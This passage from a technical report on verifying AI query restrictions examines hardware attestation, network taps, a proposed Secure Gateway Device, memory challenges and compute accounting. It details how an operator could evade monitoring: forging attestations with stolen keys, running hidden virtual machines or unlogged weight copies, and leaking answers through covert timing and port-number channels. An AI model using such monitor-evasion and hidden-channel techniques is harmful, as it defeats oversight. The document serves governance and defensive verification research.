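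Judgements about content are harder to settle than failed reruns, and critics of Cankaya's design have focused on them. Suppose the inspector wrongly flags 1% of permitted queries. On a day with no forbidden queries, 3,000 samples would produce about 30 false alarms, give or take five or six by chance. An operator with 1,000 forbidden queries in the log would add only about three alarms. The operator would not need to evade the sample, because the verifier would get used to false alarms and ignore the real ones. The critics argue that an escalation procedure can't solve this problem, because the inspector's error rate limits what any procedure could establish.

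Cankaya answers that the inspectors need only a sufficient chance of detection and a low rate of false alarms. This goal is reasonable, but inspectors, like classifiers, may do worse on the operator's real queries than in tests.

A better response is to treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely, not as a finding. At two minutes each, cleared readers could go through 33 flagged records in a little over an hour, with a good chance of recognising the three real violations among them. The verifier would then rely on the content of the queries rather than on a small rise in the number of alarms. The operator would have to let a few people read some of its text, though they could work inside the environment and report only a verdict. But with a sample of 259,000, the same error rate would produce about 2,600 false alarms a day, enough to occupy 11 full-time readers.

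Exact rules avoid most of the difficulty, because nobody has to interpret what a query meant. The parties would still have to rule out technical faults, but the operator could no longer blame the inspector's judgement.

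## How far attestation can be trusted when the operator owns the hardware

Unlike Cankaya's evaluation environment, most of the safeguards would stop working if every TEE in the operator's servers failed. The key broker, the receipts and the permitted-use gate all depend on a chip's signed statement about the software it has loaded. The operator owns and houses that chip, and can open the machine whenever nobody else is watching.

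### Five things that can fail

An attestation depends on the chip's design, its firmware, the vendor's certificate authority, the key inside the chip and the physical custody of the machine. If any of these fails, a false report can carry a valid signature.

The vendor or the factory could put a hidden weakness into the chip's design, willingly or under pressure from a government, and a verifier would probably never find it. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Because they added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the sabotage. Honest mistakes are also hard to find, because outsiders can't easily inspect the system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) describes NVIDIA's confidential mode as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and its researchers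 had to piece together how the system works to examine its security.

The vendor also writes the *firmware*, the low-level software that starts the chip and helps measure what runs on it. An attacker who controls the firmware can make the measurement meaningless. A verifier has a fair chance of noticing a known flaw, because the report includes the firmware version. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, a virtual machine can also check whether the platform has the fix for some flaws. Neither check reveals an unknown flaw. Baker and colleagues add that some firmware is stored in read-only memory and can't be repaired after manufacture.

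The *certificate authority* is the part of the vendor that certifies that chips are genuine. A dishonest employee, a thief or the vendor's own government could misuse it, and the resulting certificates would look like any others.

The vendor also generates the key in each chip. Someone at the factory could copy it, or the chip's owner could extract it later. A copied key makes the same signatures as the original, so the verifier would notice the copy only if the signed evidence conflicted, such as one chip appearing to work in two places at once.

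The operator has physical custody of the server, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't show whether anyone has opened it. Some connections inside the server may also be exposed. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that in one multi-GPU mode, traffic between GPUs is unencrypted and vulnerable to physical attack.

In August 2024 a researcher said he had extracted a root key from an Intel chip. Intel (2024) replied that the people involved had physical access to machines that were misconfigured and lacked recent updates, and that they had relied on flaws Intel had already fixed, some from as far back as 2017. This reply is probably less reassuring to a verifier than to a customer who keeps its servers up to date, because the operator being verified also has physical access and can deliberately leave a spare machine without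 updates.

### Reports without a chip

A verifier accepts a report because of two signatures. The vendor uses its secret key V to sign a certificate for the chip's attestation key A, and the chip uses A to sign the report:

certificate = Sign_V(A)

report = Sign_A(measurement, firmware version, nonce).

If someone other than the vendor can use V, they can create a new key A′ on a laptop, certify it with V, and use A′ to sign a report that lists the approved software and the latest firmware. Both signatures are valid, although no chip was involved. The verifier's nonce doesn't prevent this, because the forger can include it in the report. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept, since anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify one, can in principle attest to any software.

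A register of known chips would stop the simplest forgeries, in which a report comes from an invented chip. Intel notes that the owner of a platform can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates. Inspectors could record the identity of each chip when they install the servers and reject reports from any other chip. A forger with a copy of a registered chip's key would still pass this check.

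Another partial solution is a *physically unclonable function*, a circuit that derives a chip's identity from tiny random differences in its manufacture. The factory then has no list of keys that someone could copy. Inspectors would still have to record the right public key for each chip, and Cankaya would not rely on these circuits alone to prevent tampering.

The hardware vendor may also run the checks. NVIDIA runs one service that checks GPU attestation reports, another that publishes the known-good values for its firmware and drivers, and a third that reports whether a certificate is valid, revoked or unknown. A verifier that uses all three depends on NVIDIA for the chip, the values it is checked against and the result. Using another vendor's service doesn't necessarily add an independent check. Intel's attestation service, for example, sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA and copies NVIDIA's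 answer into its own report.

### What the vendors exclude

In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to current server platforms obtained attestation keys from them, as SecurityWeek reported.

The vendors state in their notices that their products were never meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Responding to two earlier studies, Intel wrote that such attacks, including those that reach attestation keys, are outside the protection its memory encryption offers. It pointed out that it had said so in 2021, and it did not plan to issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a security flaw. In *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the newer research, Intel acknowledged that the findings extended to recent generations of its Xeon server processors but did not change its position.

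AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential virtual machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* also treats an attack by privileged users with access to the motherboard as out of scope.

Vendors sometimes address attacks that their threat models exclude. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company offered updates for a firmware flaw that required physical access, even though the attack was outside its threat model. Intel says newer Xeon processors have an optional mode that adds protection against one of the earlier attacks. But a verifier can't count on such measures, because neither company has promised them.

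These limits make sense for the original market, where cloud customers mainly feared the provider's software and other customers. For a verifier of restricted weights, they leave out the most likely form of cheating, which is an operator tampering with hardware it owns. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to understand how the platform is physically protected, so a verifier needs evidence of the site's physical security as well as the chip's attestation.

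### What a stolen key does to the log

An operator with a stolen attestation key can forge receipts. It can also send the key broker a false report, receive the key that decrypts the weights, and run the model in software that has no gate and writes no receipts. Meanwhile, the approved server can keep answering permitted queries and producing an accurate log of them.

Revoking the stolen key lets the broker refuse the next request, but the operator already has the weights in readable form and can copy them. After that, only evidence from outside the chips, such as network traffic records, might reveal the forbidden runs.

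The theft also casts doubt on existing records. As Help Net Security points out, a valid signature doesn't show whether the signer was authorised or had extracted the key from the hardware. Suppose inspectors found the example server intact on 1 March, and the verifier learns on 30 June that the operator has its key. The theft could have happened on any day in between, so about 120 million records are in doubt, including all the honest ones from before the theft. Monthly inspections would have reduced that to about 30 million.

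Records from before 1 March are safer if the verifier received the log's Merkle roots at the time, because the operator can't use a key stolen in April to change February's log unnoticed. This reasoning fails if the inspectors didn't know what to look for. An intelligence service may use an attack for years before an academic discovers it, and the verifier would then have to question every record since the operator received the chip.

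The verifier can still use reruns and cryptographic proofs to test the accuracy of individual records, because neither depends on the stolen key. But it can no longer be sure that the approved software answered the queries, refused the forbidden ones and wrote a receipt for each run, so the log may be incomplete.

### A verdict for each case

In the commercial case, attestation can serve as the main evidence if the customer also knows where the machines are and who guards them. The chip vendor is independent of the host and would risk its reputation by forging certificates for it. A host that only wants to save money has little reason to pay for a physical attack and would lose business if its customers found out. The developer of a very dangerous model should be more cautious, because a foreign intelligence service might bribe the host's staff to open a server.

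In the *regulatory case*, attestation is useful supporting evidence, but the regulator shouldn't depend on it until somebody other than the developer controls access to the machines, because the developer's engineers can enter the building at any hour. However, a physical attack needs several skilled people, any of whom might report it, and a covert adversary has to consider that risk. Some developers also design their own chips. Baker and colleagues list Google among the chip designers that have built or announced a form of confidential computing. If such a company runs a restricted model on its own chips, the operator is also the vendor, and the regulator has only the company's word that its certificates are accurate.

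In the *treaty case*, a valid attestation is weak evidence, and no claim should rest on it alone. A state can buy spare servers of the same type and practise an attack on them in private until it works reliably. It may also be able to compel a vendor in its territory to certify false keys. Gloria Z thinks depending only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable, and Cankaya doubts that rivals would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. A failed attestation would still be worth investigating, since it could reveal a careless violation.

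### The dispute over chips that both sides trust

Researchers disagree about whether to improve these chips until rivals can trust them or to design verification so that nobody has to.

Gloria Z wants to build on commercial TEEs because companies already pay for them. The features that let a customer verify that its data is private can also let an auditor verify that the approved software is running, so governments would be adding requirements to existing products instead of asking for a new industry. Ordinary bugs are numerous, but years of testing can reduce them. Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the main gap, since outsiders can't inspect how vendors design and make their chips. If one auditor were allowed into the factory, everyone else would still have to trust that auditor.

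Open designs might narrow the gap. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security hardware, and some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Gloria Z expects more components to follow, just as rivals already share encryption algorithms. However, Gloria Z admits that companies gain little from protecting their products against the most extreme attackers, and that nobody has settled on a design that removes the need to trust the vendor's keys.

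Cankaya recommends giving very low priority to making processors that two rival states both trust. A buyer can't prove that a complex chip has no hidden weakness, and Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Cankaya would therefore not trust a processor, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it had made and assembled it at home. Each side would rely on its own processors, as in the evaluation environment. The only parts both sides would have to inspect are simple ones, such as the glass splitters, which either side could take to a laboratory at short notice.

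Harack and colleagues describe two ways to approximate what they call verifiable confidential computing, in which an operator shows that all its computations followed the rules while revealing nothing else. The first uses confidential-computing features already present in leading AI chips to produce commitments to the data and code. The second uses devices in the network to commit to the traffic. In both, the operator later opens the committed data inside a neutral data centre that they propose for audits. Both approaches assume joint inspection and continuous monitoring of the hardware, so even the first doesn't require a state to trust a rival's chip that it can't inspect or monitor. The two could run side by side with different roots of trust, so that a stolen attestation key would not be enough to forge the network's commitments.

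Baker and colleagues treat the chip as one of their six layers of verification. It offers the most detailed view of what a model is doing, which must be inferred from outside at every other layer. It also has severe security problems. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security features. They add that chip companies rarely offer more than $100,000 for finding even a critical hardware flaw, which is little compared with an intelligence agency's budget. If a flaw can't be repaired, the owner may have to replace the chip. At $30,000 each, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues acknowledge, however, that existing features may turn out to be secure enough.

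Petrie and colleagues propose licence-checking chips as one use of what they call *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could see all data and instructions going in and out and sign statements about the chip's work. The chip's owner or a group of states could set the rules it enforced. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold both processors and all their memory. If someone tried to open it, the enclosure would erase the secrets inside, including the signing key, and could permanently disable the AI chip. Anyone could audit the design, and all parties would monitor the supply chain.

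| | Where the trusted part is | What protects it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloria Z | Commercial processors and GPUs | Vendors now, open designs later | On sale, but trust in vendors' keys is unsolved |
| Cankaya | Separate devices, each trusted by one side | Guards, inspections and cross-checks | Not yet built; meant to be deployable in weeks or months |
| Harack and colleagues | Existing chips, network devices or both | Joint inspection and monitoring | Rules on data-centre computing not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |
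| Baker and colleagues | Chips, outside devices and people | Different for each layer | Interviews and whistleblower programmes first; technical layers need much more research |
| Petrie and colleagues | A processor beside the AI chip | A self-erasing enclosure | No date; early versions may be less secure |

The proposals differ most over whether anyone can verify a complex chip. Gloria Z hopes that open designs will eventually make this possible, as do Petrie and colleagues. Cankaya expects no solution soon enough to matter. Harack and colleagues think that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished, cutting-edge chip without destroying it, but that rivals could jointly make simpler chips with older manufacturing methods. Those methods would be good enough for a network monitor's chip but not for a competitive AI chip.

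Petrie and colleagues also want an enclosure that can withstand attack by a state on its own, whereas Cankaya thinks that full protection against tampering may never exist and assumes that cameras, sensors or people will watch the equipment for the foreseeable future. A flexHEG could stop a forbidden run, while Cankaya's system can only detect it afterwards. Prevention is more valuable for restricted weights, but Baker and colleagues warn that whoever controls a lock that can block runs could abuse it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

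Cankaya's argument is stronger for a treaty signed in the next few years, because states would have to start with the chips they already own, and an open design published now wouldn't make those chips easier to inspect. Gloria Z's plan is more persuasive for contracts and domestic regulation, where somewhat better commercial hardware would help even if it never satisfied a rival state.

### Remedies

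*Neutral hosting* addresses the problem most directly, because the operator no longer has the machine. It is more practical for restricted weights than for AI in general, because the example model runs on a single server, which a neutral country could house in a locked room. But the operator would have to send its queries and encrypted weights there, and the host could cut off access in a crisis. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre only for checking computations, so routinely running the model in one would be a larger concession.

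If the server stays with the operator, guards can limit what the operator does to it. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and using sensors to detect suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would work in teams of people with different backgrounds who watch one another. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so keeping two guards from each side on duty would take about twenty. That is expensive for one server but not for a data centre with thousands.

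A *self-erasing enclosure* needs fewer people. A failed attack would leave visible evidence, because the chip could no longer sign anything. However, a state could buy several enclosures and experiment until it found a way in. The parties would also need a rule for accidents, since a false alarm could destroy a working server and look like an attempt to cheat.

*Seals* are cheaper but show tampering only when somebody examines them. If inspectors check monthly, a broken seal leaves up to a month of records in doubt, and the operator may already have the weights. A skilled operator might also replace the seal with a convincing copy. Seals therefore work best in a room that cameras or guards already watch.

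Using chips from several vendors protects against one dishonest vendor only if each chip checks the same work. A server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs doesn't meet this condition, because each company vouches only for its own part. The verifier has to trust both, and a failure by either could undermine the evidence. Redundancy requires running the same query on two complete platforms and comparing the answers, which doubles the computing unless the verifier repeats only a sample of queries. It also gives limited protection against an operator who can open both machines, since the attacks in the 2025 research affected both Intel's and AMD's products.

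*Open designs* let both sides look for mistakes and hidden functions, but don't show that the factory followed the design. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved research problem. Even if that worked, the scan might destroy the chip, so inspectors could test only a sample. Suppose they destroyed 30 chips out of 1,000, which would cost $900,000 for chips priced like the H100. If the factory had altered 100 of the 1,000, the inspectors would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If it had altered only one, their chance would be 3%, and one altered chip may be enough for an operator to obtain the weights.

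*Prompt revocation* limits the damage once somebody discovers a theft. The verifier should check each attestation that supports the receipts for revoked certificates, as the key broker does. NVIDIA offers software that stores certificate status locally, but if an isolated site relied on a day-old copy, the example server could produce up to a million more records before the verifier rejected its chip. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips stop working unless they install a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. That is a useful backstop, but the example server could answer 90 million queries in three months.

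Revocation is also hard to use when a flaw affects a whole product line. Revoking every certificate would stop honest customers' chips from passing attestation along with the thief's, so the vendor may delay or refuse. An agreement should therefore let the verifier withdraw its approval without waiting for the vendor, and should specify what the operator must do next, such as suspending the model or running it only under guard until the chips are replaced.

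## Finding runs that never entered the log

To answer a forbidden query, an operator needs a readable copy of the restricted weights and a machine to run it on. The key broker, the receipts and the audits cover only the copy and the machine that the verifier knows about. Even if that machine's log is complete and accurate, the operator can run the model elsewhere, or even on the same server, without logging it.

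### Three routes around a perfect log

The operator can start a second virtual machine beside the approved one. TEEs isolate virtual machines from each other, so the approved software can't detect the second machine, and its attestation looks the same either way. Gloria Z calls the difference between attesting one deployment and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan". If the example server's GPUs have 80 gigabytes of memory each, three can hold the 200-gigabyte model, which could leave five for other work. The operator could also shut down the approved machine, run something else and restart it. The broker's records would show the restart but not what ran in between, and half an hour is enough for more than 20,000 queries.

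Requiring every chip to attest that it is running the approved software would partly solve this problem. Gloria Z suggests that this might give completeness within one building. On the example server, the processor and all eight GPUs would have to attest to the same launch often enough to reveal a restart. The verifier would still rely on reports from chips that the operator owns.

A second virtual machine can't decrypt the restricted weights without the broker's key, but it doesn't need the key if the operator has an unencrypted copy. Someone may have kept one from before the weights were encrypted, or used a stolen attestation key to obtain one later.

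The operator can also use *machines the verifier doesn't know of*. Baker and colleagues distinguish hidden machines inside a known data centre from those at a separate site. Inspectors may come across hidden machines while checking a known data centre, but they have to find a separate site first. The worst combination is an earlier copy of the weights on a machine at an unknown site, because it needs no key from the broker and sends nothing through a monitored cable.

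The available methods cover some of these routes better than others. Network taps copy the traffic on a cable, and memory challenges test what a server has in memory.

| Method | Second virtual machine on a known server | Earlier copy of the weights | Unknown machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key broker's records | Only if it requests the key | No | No |
| Network taps | Yes, if its answers leave through a tapped cable | Only if someone sends or runs it through a tapped cable | No |
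| Memory challenges | Yes, if it needs memory of its own | Only if someone loads it on a tested server | No |
| Power and counter readings | Only heavy use | Only heavy use on a metered server | No |
| Chip tracking | No | No | Large clusters, but probably not single servers |
| Staff reports and intelligence | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

### Network taps

A hidden run is of little use to the operator unless someone receives the answer. If every cable out of the server passes through a tap, the answer has to appear in the recorded traffic in some form. Cankaya proposes a system that works as follows:

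1. *Draw a perimeter.* The parties choose a group of servers and put a tap on every cable that connects it to the outside. Guards and inspectors make sure that there are no other connections.
2. *Hash all traffic.* The tap copies everything that crosses the perimeter, including file transfers, administrators' commands and other customers' data. It hashes the data in groups of packets without interpreting them, so its circuits can be simple and need no software.
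3. *Send the commitments.* The hashes go to the verifier along a fibre, and a glass splitter gives the operator a copy. The tap adds no timestamps, because it could hide data in their last digits. Each party notes when the hashes arrive.
4. *Keep the traffic.* The operator recomputes the hashes to check the tap. It stores the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that lists which hashes cover which queries, answers and files.
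5. *Explain the traffic.* The verifier later picks some hashes, and the operator has to produce the data behind them inside the evaluation environment and show what generated it.

For models that answer queries, Cankaya thinks a perimeter could enclose as few as several hundred accelerators. A smaller perimeter is better for restricted weights. If the perimeter enclosed a whole building, an employee could read a forbidden answer at a desk inside it, and the answer would never pass a tap. The example model fits on one server, so the perimeter could be drawn at that server's cables.

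*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al.) gives an example of the last step. The server sends an answer of 120 tokens and then one of 70, with each token in its own packet. The tap hashes 150 packets at a time, so the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the remaining 40 tokens fall under the next hash. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the operator submits both prompts and both answers. The evaluation environment reruns the prompts, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If one of the original packets had carried part of a hidden answer, the operator would have to either leave that part out, and the hashes would not match, or include it and explain it.

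A small random sample will probably miss a single hidden answer. But comparing traffic with receipts takes much less computing than rerunning the model, so the verifier could check every packet, require a matching receipt for each outgoing answer, and rerun only a sample. The operator would have to let all of its text into the evaluation environment.

A year of the example server's traffic would fit on two hard disks of the kind priced in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, at about €500 each. Services that stream answers one token at a time wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, so at half a billion output tokens a day, the server would send about 100 gigabytes daily, or 37 terabytes a year. The paper estimates a cost of about €22.5 million at a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, which is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre itself.

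Recomputing traffic is harder than storing it. Cankaya wants the operator to be able to recompute all or almost all outgoing traffic from incoming traffic, but asks other researchers how feasible this is, because much of the traffic is unrelated to running a model. Ordinary operating systems also divide the same data into different packets each time, so the operator must either store the exact packets or use networking software that always divides data the same way. Cankaya reports that researchers had demonstrated such software but had not yet published the work.

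Activity on a server used only for restricted weights should be easier to explain than activity in a general data centre. The agreement could ban other customers and remote administration, and allow software updates only at set times. Any outgoing traffic that the agreement did not allow would then be grounds for an investigation.

### The Secure Gateway Device

The operator can hide data in how it sends packets as well as in their contents, so hashing the contents isn't enough. For example, a computer that opens an internet connection picks a port number, often from a range of 28,232 values. Each choice can carry nearly 15 bits, so about 5,400 connections could leak ten kilobytes of text. The operator could also encode data by varying the gaps between packets.

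The *Secure Gateway Device*, the design at the centre of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, combines a tap with an *active warden*, a device that rewrites traffic to destroy such messages. It would usually sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. It treats outgoing traffic like this:

1. The operator's and the verifier's machines each commit to a random number, reveal it and combine the two with ⊕. Neither party can choose the result.
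2. The warden replaces port numbers and other freely chosen header fields with these random numbers, and sets unused padding to zero. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right computer.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. A separate processor hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier.
5. A device controlled by the operator adjusts the timing of the hashes, so that the verifier's hash processor can't send hidden messages either.

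The warden chooses the new values at random because attackers who could predict them could hijack connections. Glass splitters let each party watch the other's equipment without trusting a chip the other supplied. If the traffic is still encrypted when it reaches the device, the device hashes it as is, and the operator has to keep the keys so that auditors can read the traffic later.

No one has built the device yet. The researchers' simulation in Python handled about 39 million bits a second, roughly four times the example server's average output of 9 million, but it doesn't show that real hardware would resist an attack. The evidence for the separate parts is better. Other researchers turned a commercial network switch into an active warden that worked at 100 billion bits a second, and Cankaya notes that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 commercial devices to record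 trading traffic. The paper estimates that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

The device would leave several hidden channels open. The table shows how quickly each could send a forbidden answer of 2,000 characters, or about 500 tokens. The capacities come from the two papers, with the token figure scaled to the example server.

| Hidden channel | Capacity | Time to send the answer |
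|---|---|---|
| Number of packets released every 10 milliseconds on a full 100-gigabit link | 1,900 bits a second | 8 seconds |
| Choice of tokens in approved answers | 580 bits a second | 28 seconds |
| Radio, power lines and similar, if held to 1,000 bits a second | 1,000 bits a second | 16 seconds |
| Faked hardware faults among 200,000 GPUs | 1,250 bits a day | 13 days |

Some of these channels have remedies. The warden can send a fixed number of packets for each connection in a fixed order, so that the operator can signal only by opening and closing connections. Exact reruns would expose altered tokens. Faked faults are hardly a threat on the example server. At the failure rate the paper assumes, its eight GPUs together would suffer an unexpected fault about once every 260 days, so frequent faults would look suspicious.

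Radio and power-line signals bypass the device, so the site needs shielding, filters, jammers and sensors. Cankaya considers keeping such signals below a few thousand bits a second much more achievable than eliminating them. That limit is a sensible target for preventing the theft of a large model, but a short forbidden answer could still be sent in seconds.

The device also does little to keep forbidden questions out. Users' prompts vary so much that the operator can hide a second message in them, and the paper leaves rewriting prompts to future research. The verifier therefore has to assume that a hidden question can get in, and has to concentrate on the answer instead.

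### Memory challenges

A second model needs space in memory, so the verifier can fill the spare memory with random data and then test whether the data is still there. Random data can't be compressed, so the operator would have to delete some of it to make room for the second model.

The example server's GPUs have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and the approved model takes up 200. If the verifier filled 300 of the remaining 440, the server would have 140 left for processing conversations. A second full copy of the model wouldn't fit in that space, but a version with 4-bit weights might, since it takes only about 50 gigabytes. To rule that out, the verifier would have to fill more of the memory, which would limit how many queries the server could handle at once.

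To test the memory, the verifier asks for the data at a random address and times the reply. If the operator had deleted 50 of the 300 gigabytes, a sixth of the data, 25 such requests would have a 99% chance of including at least one for missing data. But the operator could fetch the missing data from somewhere else, so the verifier also has to fill the processor's memory and the disks, and set a deadline too short for a reply from another server.

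Cankaya draws on product specifications and published benchmarks for the timings:

| Where the data is | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Main memory of the same server | 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds |
| Memory of another server, over a fast network link | 1 to 2 microseconds |
| A very fast solid-state disk | 3 to 6 microseconds |

On a carefully tuned connection, the measured times vary by tens to a few hundred billionths of a second. Cankaya estimates that a second server would add a delay about ten times as large as this variation, which should be enough to reveal that server. The measuring device has to be close to the server, since network switches and ordinary system software add less predictable delays.

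As far as Cankaya knows, no one has shown that a timing probe on a network can tell one server's memory from another's. The published figures make it plausible, but they come from separate components, not from a test against a cheating operator. Earlier experiments worked over shorter distances. One distinguished a phone's working memory from its slower flash storage, and another tested a GPU from the processor in the same machine. Researchers still need to develop a protocol that leaves the server free for normal work and find out what an operator could hide in its disks' reserve capacity.

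The operator could also remove the random data between tests and put it back in time for the next one. But it would have to store the data somewhere, and a network tap would detect 50 gigabytes leaving the server and returning. Unpredictable questions would also make it harder to restore the data in time. Taps and memory challenges therefore support each other, though Cankaya treats the challenges as optional.

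Filling all of a server's memory and storage can also clear it before monitoring begins, since this overwrites any old copies of the weights. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole group of servers and hours for the disks. That is short enough to do once, but an hourly wipe would take up much of the server's time.

Gloria Z describes a related test that requires a GPU to do a quick calculation with the approved weights. A GPU that had swapped them for another model couldn't finish in time. Neither test can detect misuse of the approved copy, because an operator that has taken over the serving software can use the weights already in memory.

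### Power, counters and how much may go unexplained

Compute accounting compares the work that a machine could have done with the work that its operator declared. The verifier can estimate the total from the server's electricity use:

operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy.

The second factor is hard to know because it depends on the type of calculation, how much data the chip moves and even the temperature. Baker and colleagues note that Meta's computing speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day when it trained Llama 3. They also find no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of work from such measurements, because chips can run at anything from below 1% to about 90% of their peak speed.

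A verifier can instead assume that the operator's software is efficient and calculate how long the declared work should have taken. The example server runs at 30% of its peak speed. If its operator secretly improved the software to reach 31%, the server could finish the declared million queries and answer about 33,000 more in the same day. A change in power use might reveal the improvement, but Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to imitate the expected pattern.

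*Performance counters*, which are built into chips and count events such as completed instructions, could give more detail. They also create a privacy risk. Gloria Z cites the CounterSEVeillance attack, which used them to learn secrets from inside a TEE. The operator also owns the chip that does the counting. Counters and power meters can help detect a server that is busy when its log shows no work, but neither shows what anyone asked the model.

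The acceptable margin of error depends on what the agreement restricts. A hidden 1% of the example server's capacity is 2.4 × 10^13 operations a second. To reach the 10^24 operations that the draft MIRI treaty uses as its strict threshold for training, the operator would need

10^24 ÷ (2.4 × 10^13) ≈ 4.2 × 10^10 seconds,

or about 1,300 years. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, the same share would take about a year at 30% of peak speed, or just under four months at full speed, so inspectors would still have time to notice and investigate. On the example server, the hidden 1% answers about 10,000 queries on the first day.

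One query uses a millionth of the server's daily capacity, or 0.0001%, so a meter that is accurate to 1% is 10,000 times too coarse to detect it. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. They think only network taps and security features in the chips might be able to verify compliance with rules on such small-scale use.

A query restriction should therefore set its tolerance in answers and bytes, not as a share of computing capacity. No outgoing answer should lack a receipt. To keep an operator from smuggling out even one 2,000-character answer a day, the hidden channels together would have to carry less than

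16,000 bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.2 bits a second.

That is about 5,000 times stricter than a limit of 1,000 bits a second, which is good enough against the theft of a one-terabyte model because copying it out would take about 250 years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* concedes that trying to block every bit is probably futile. Taps can greatly reduce the number of forbidden answers that leave a site, but a verifier that can't tolerate even one has to prevent the run itself.

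### Copies and machines outside the site

None of these methods can find a copy of the weights held outside the monitored site. A tap can't detect a copy carried out on a disk, and a power meter can't measure a server running elsewhere. The verifier needs other evidence about where the chips are, who had access to the weights and what the staff know.

*Chip tracking* helps most against large hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues propose checking the locations and owners of randomly chosen AI chips from manufacture to destruction, possibly with an exemption for people who own only a few. That exemption may be reasonable for rules on large-scale training, but the example model needs only eight chips, or as few as three if it runs more slowly. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If eight of those were missing and inspectors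 checked 10,000 at random, they would have about a 2% chance of picking a missing one.

The operator might not need AI chips. Schnabl and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion parameters at 1.84 tokens a second without a GPU. If speed falls in proportion to model size, a machine with enough memory could run the example model and write a 500-token answer in about an hour. That would be too slow for a public service, but fast enough for someone who needs only a few forbidden answers.

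Inspections can establish whether a known data centre has unlisted servers, power cables or backup generators. Satellite images may reveal a large undeclared data centre, but not a single server. Baker and colleagues also discuss chips that work only with a current licence, which would make a hidden cluster useless. States would first have to find the chip factories and the older chips that lack this restriction.

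Staff may know about a copy of the weights that no instrument can detect. To give whistleblowers a safe way to speak, Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator regularly send relevant employees to an office guarded by the verifier. Because these visits would be routine, the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. This works better for large projects, which employ hundreds of people, than for a secret that two engineers could keep, so Baker and colleagues doubt that interviews and whistleblower programmes would reliably expose small-scale use.

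*Custody records* for the weights would address the problem earlier by listing every disk and backup that ever held a readable version, who had access to each and when each was destroyed. They should also cover checkpoints, the versions saved during training, because a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. One of the example treaty rules in Cankaya would require developers to give an independent body a commitment to every checkpoint. Inspectors could use the commitments to work out which files to ask about and to help recognise exact copies, but not to find out how many copies exist.

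These records are much stronger evidence if monitoring starts before training ends. With guards and taps already in place, anyone taking a copy of the weights would have to send 200 gigabytes through a monitored cable or carry a disk past the guards. If monitoring starts afterwards, the verifier has only the operator's account of what happened to copies made earlier.

In the commercial case, this is a smaller problem for the developer, which can give the host only an encrypted file. A regulator oversees a company whose engineers worked with readable weights throughout training, so it should ask for custody records from that period and interview the people who had access. In the treaty case, a state could have saved a copy to a disk years before signing and can leave it there until it needs the model. Inspectors could search every declared site without finding that disk, so treaty drafters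 should assume that hidden copies may exist of any model trained before monitoring began.
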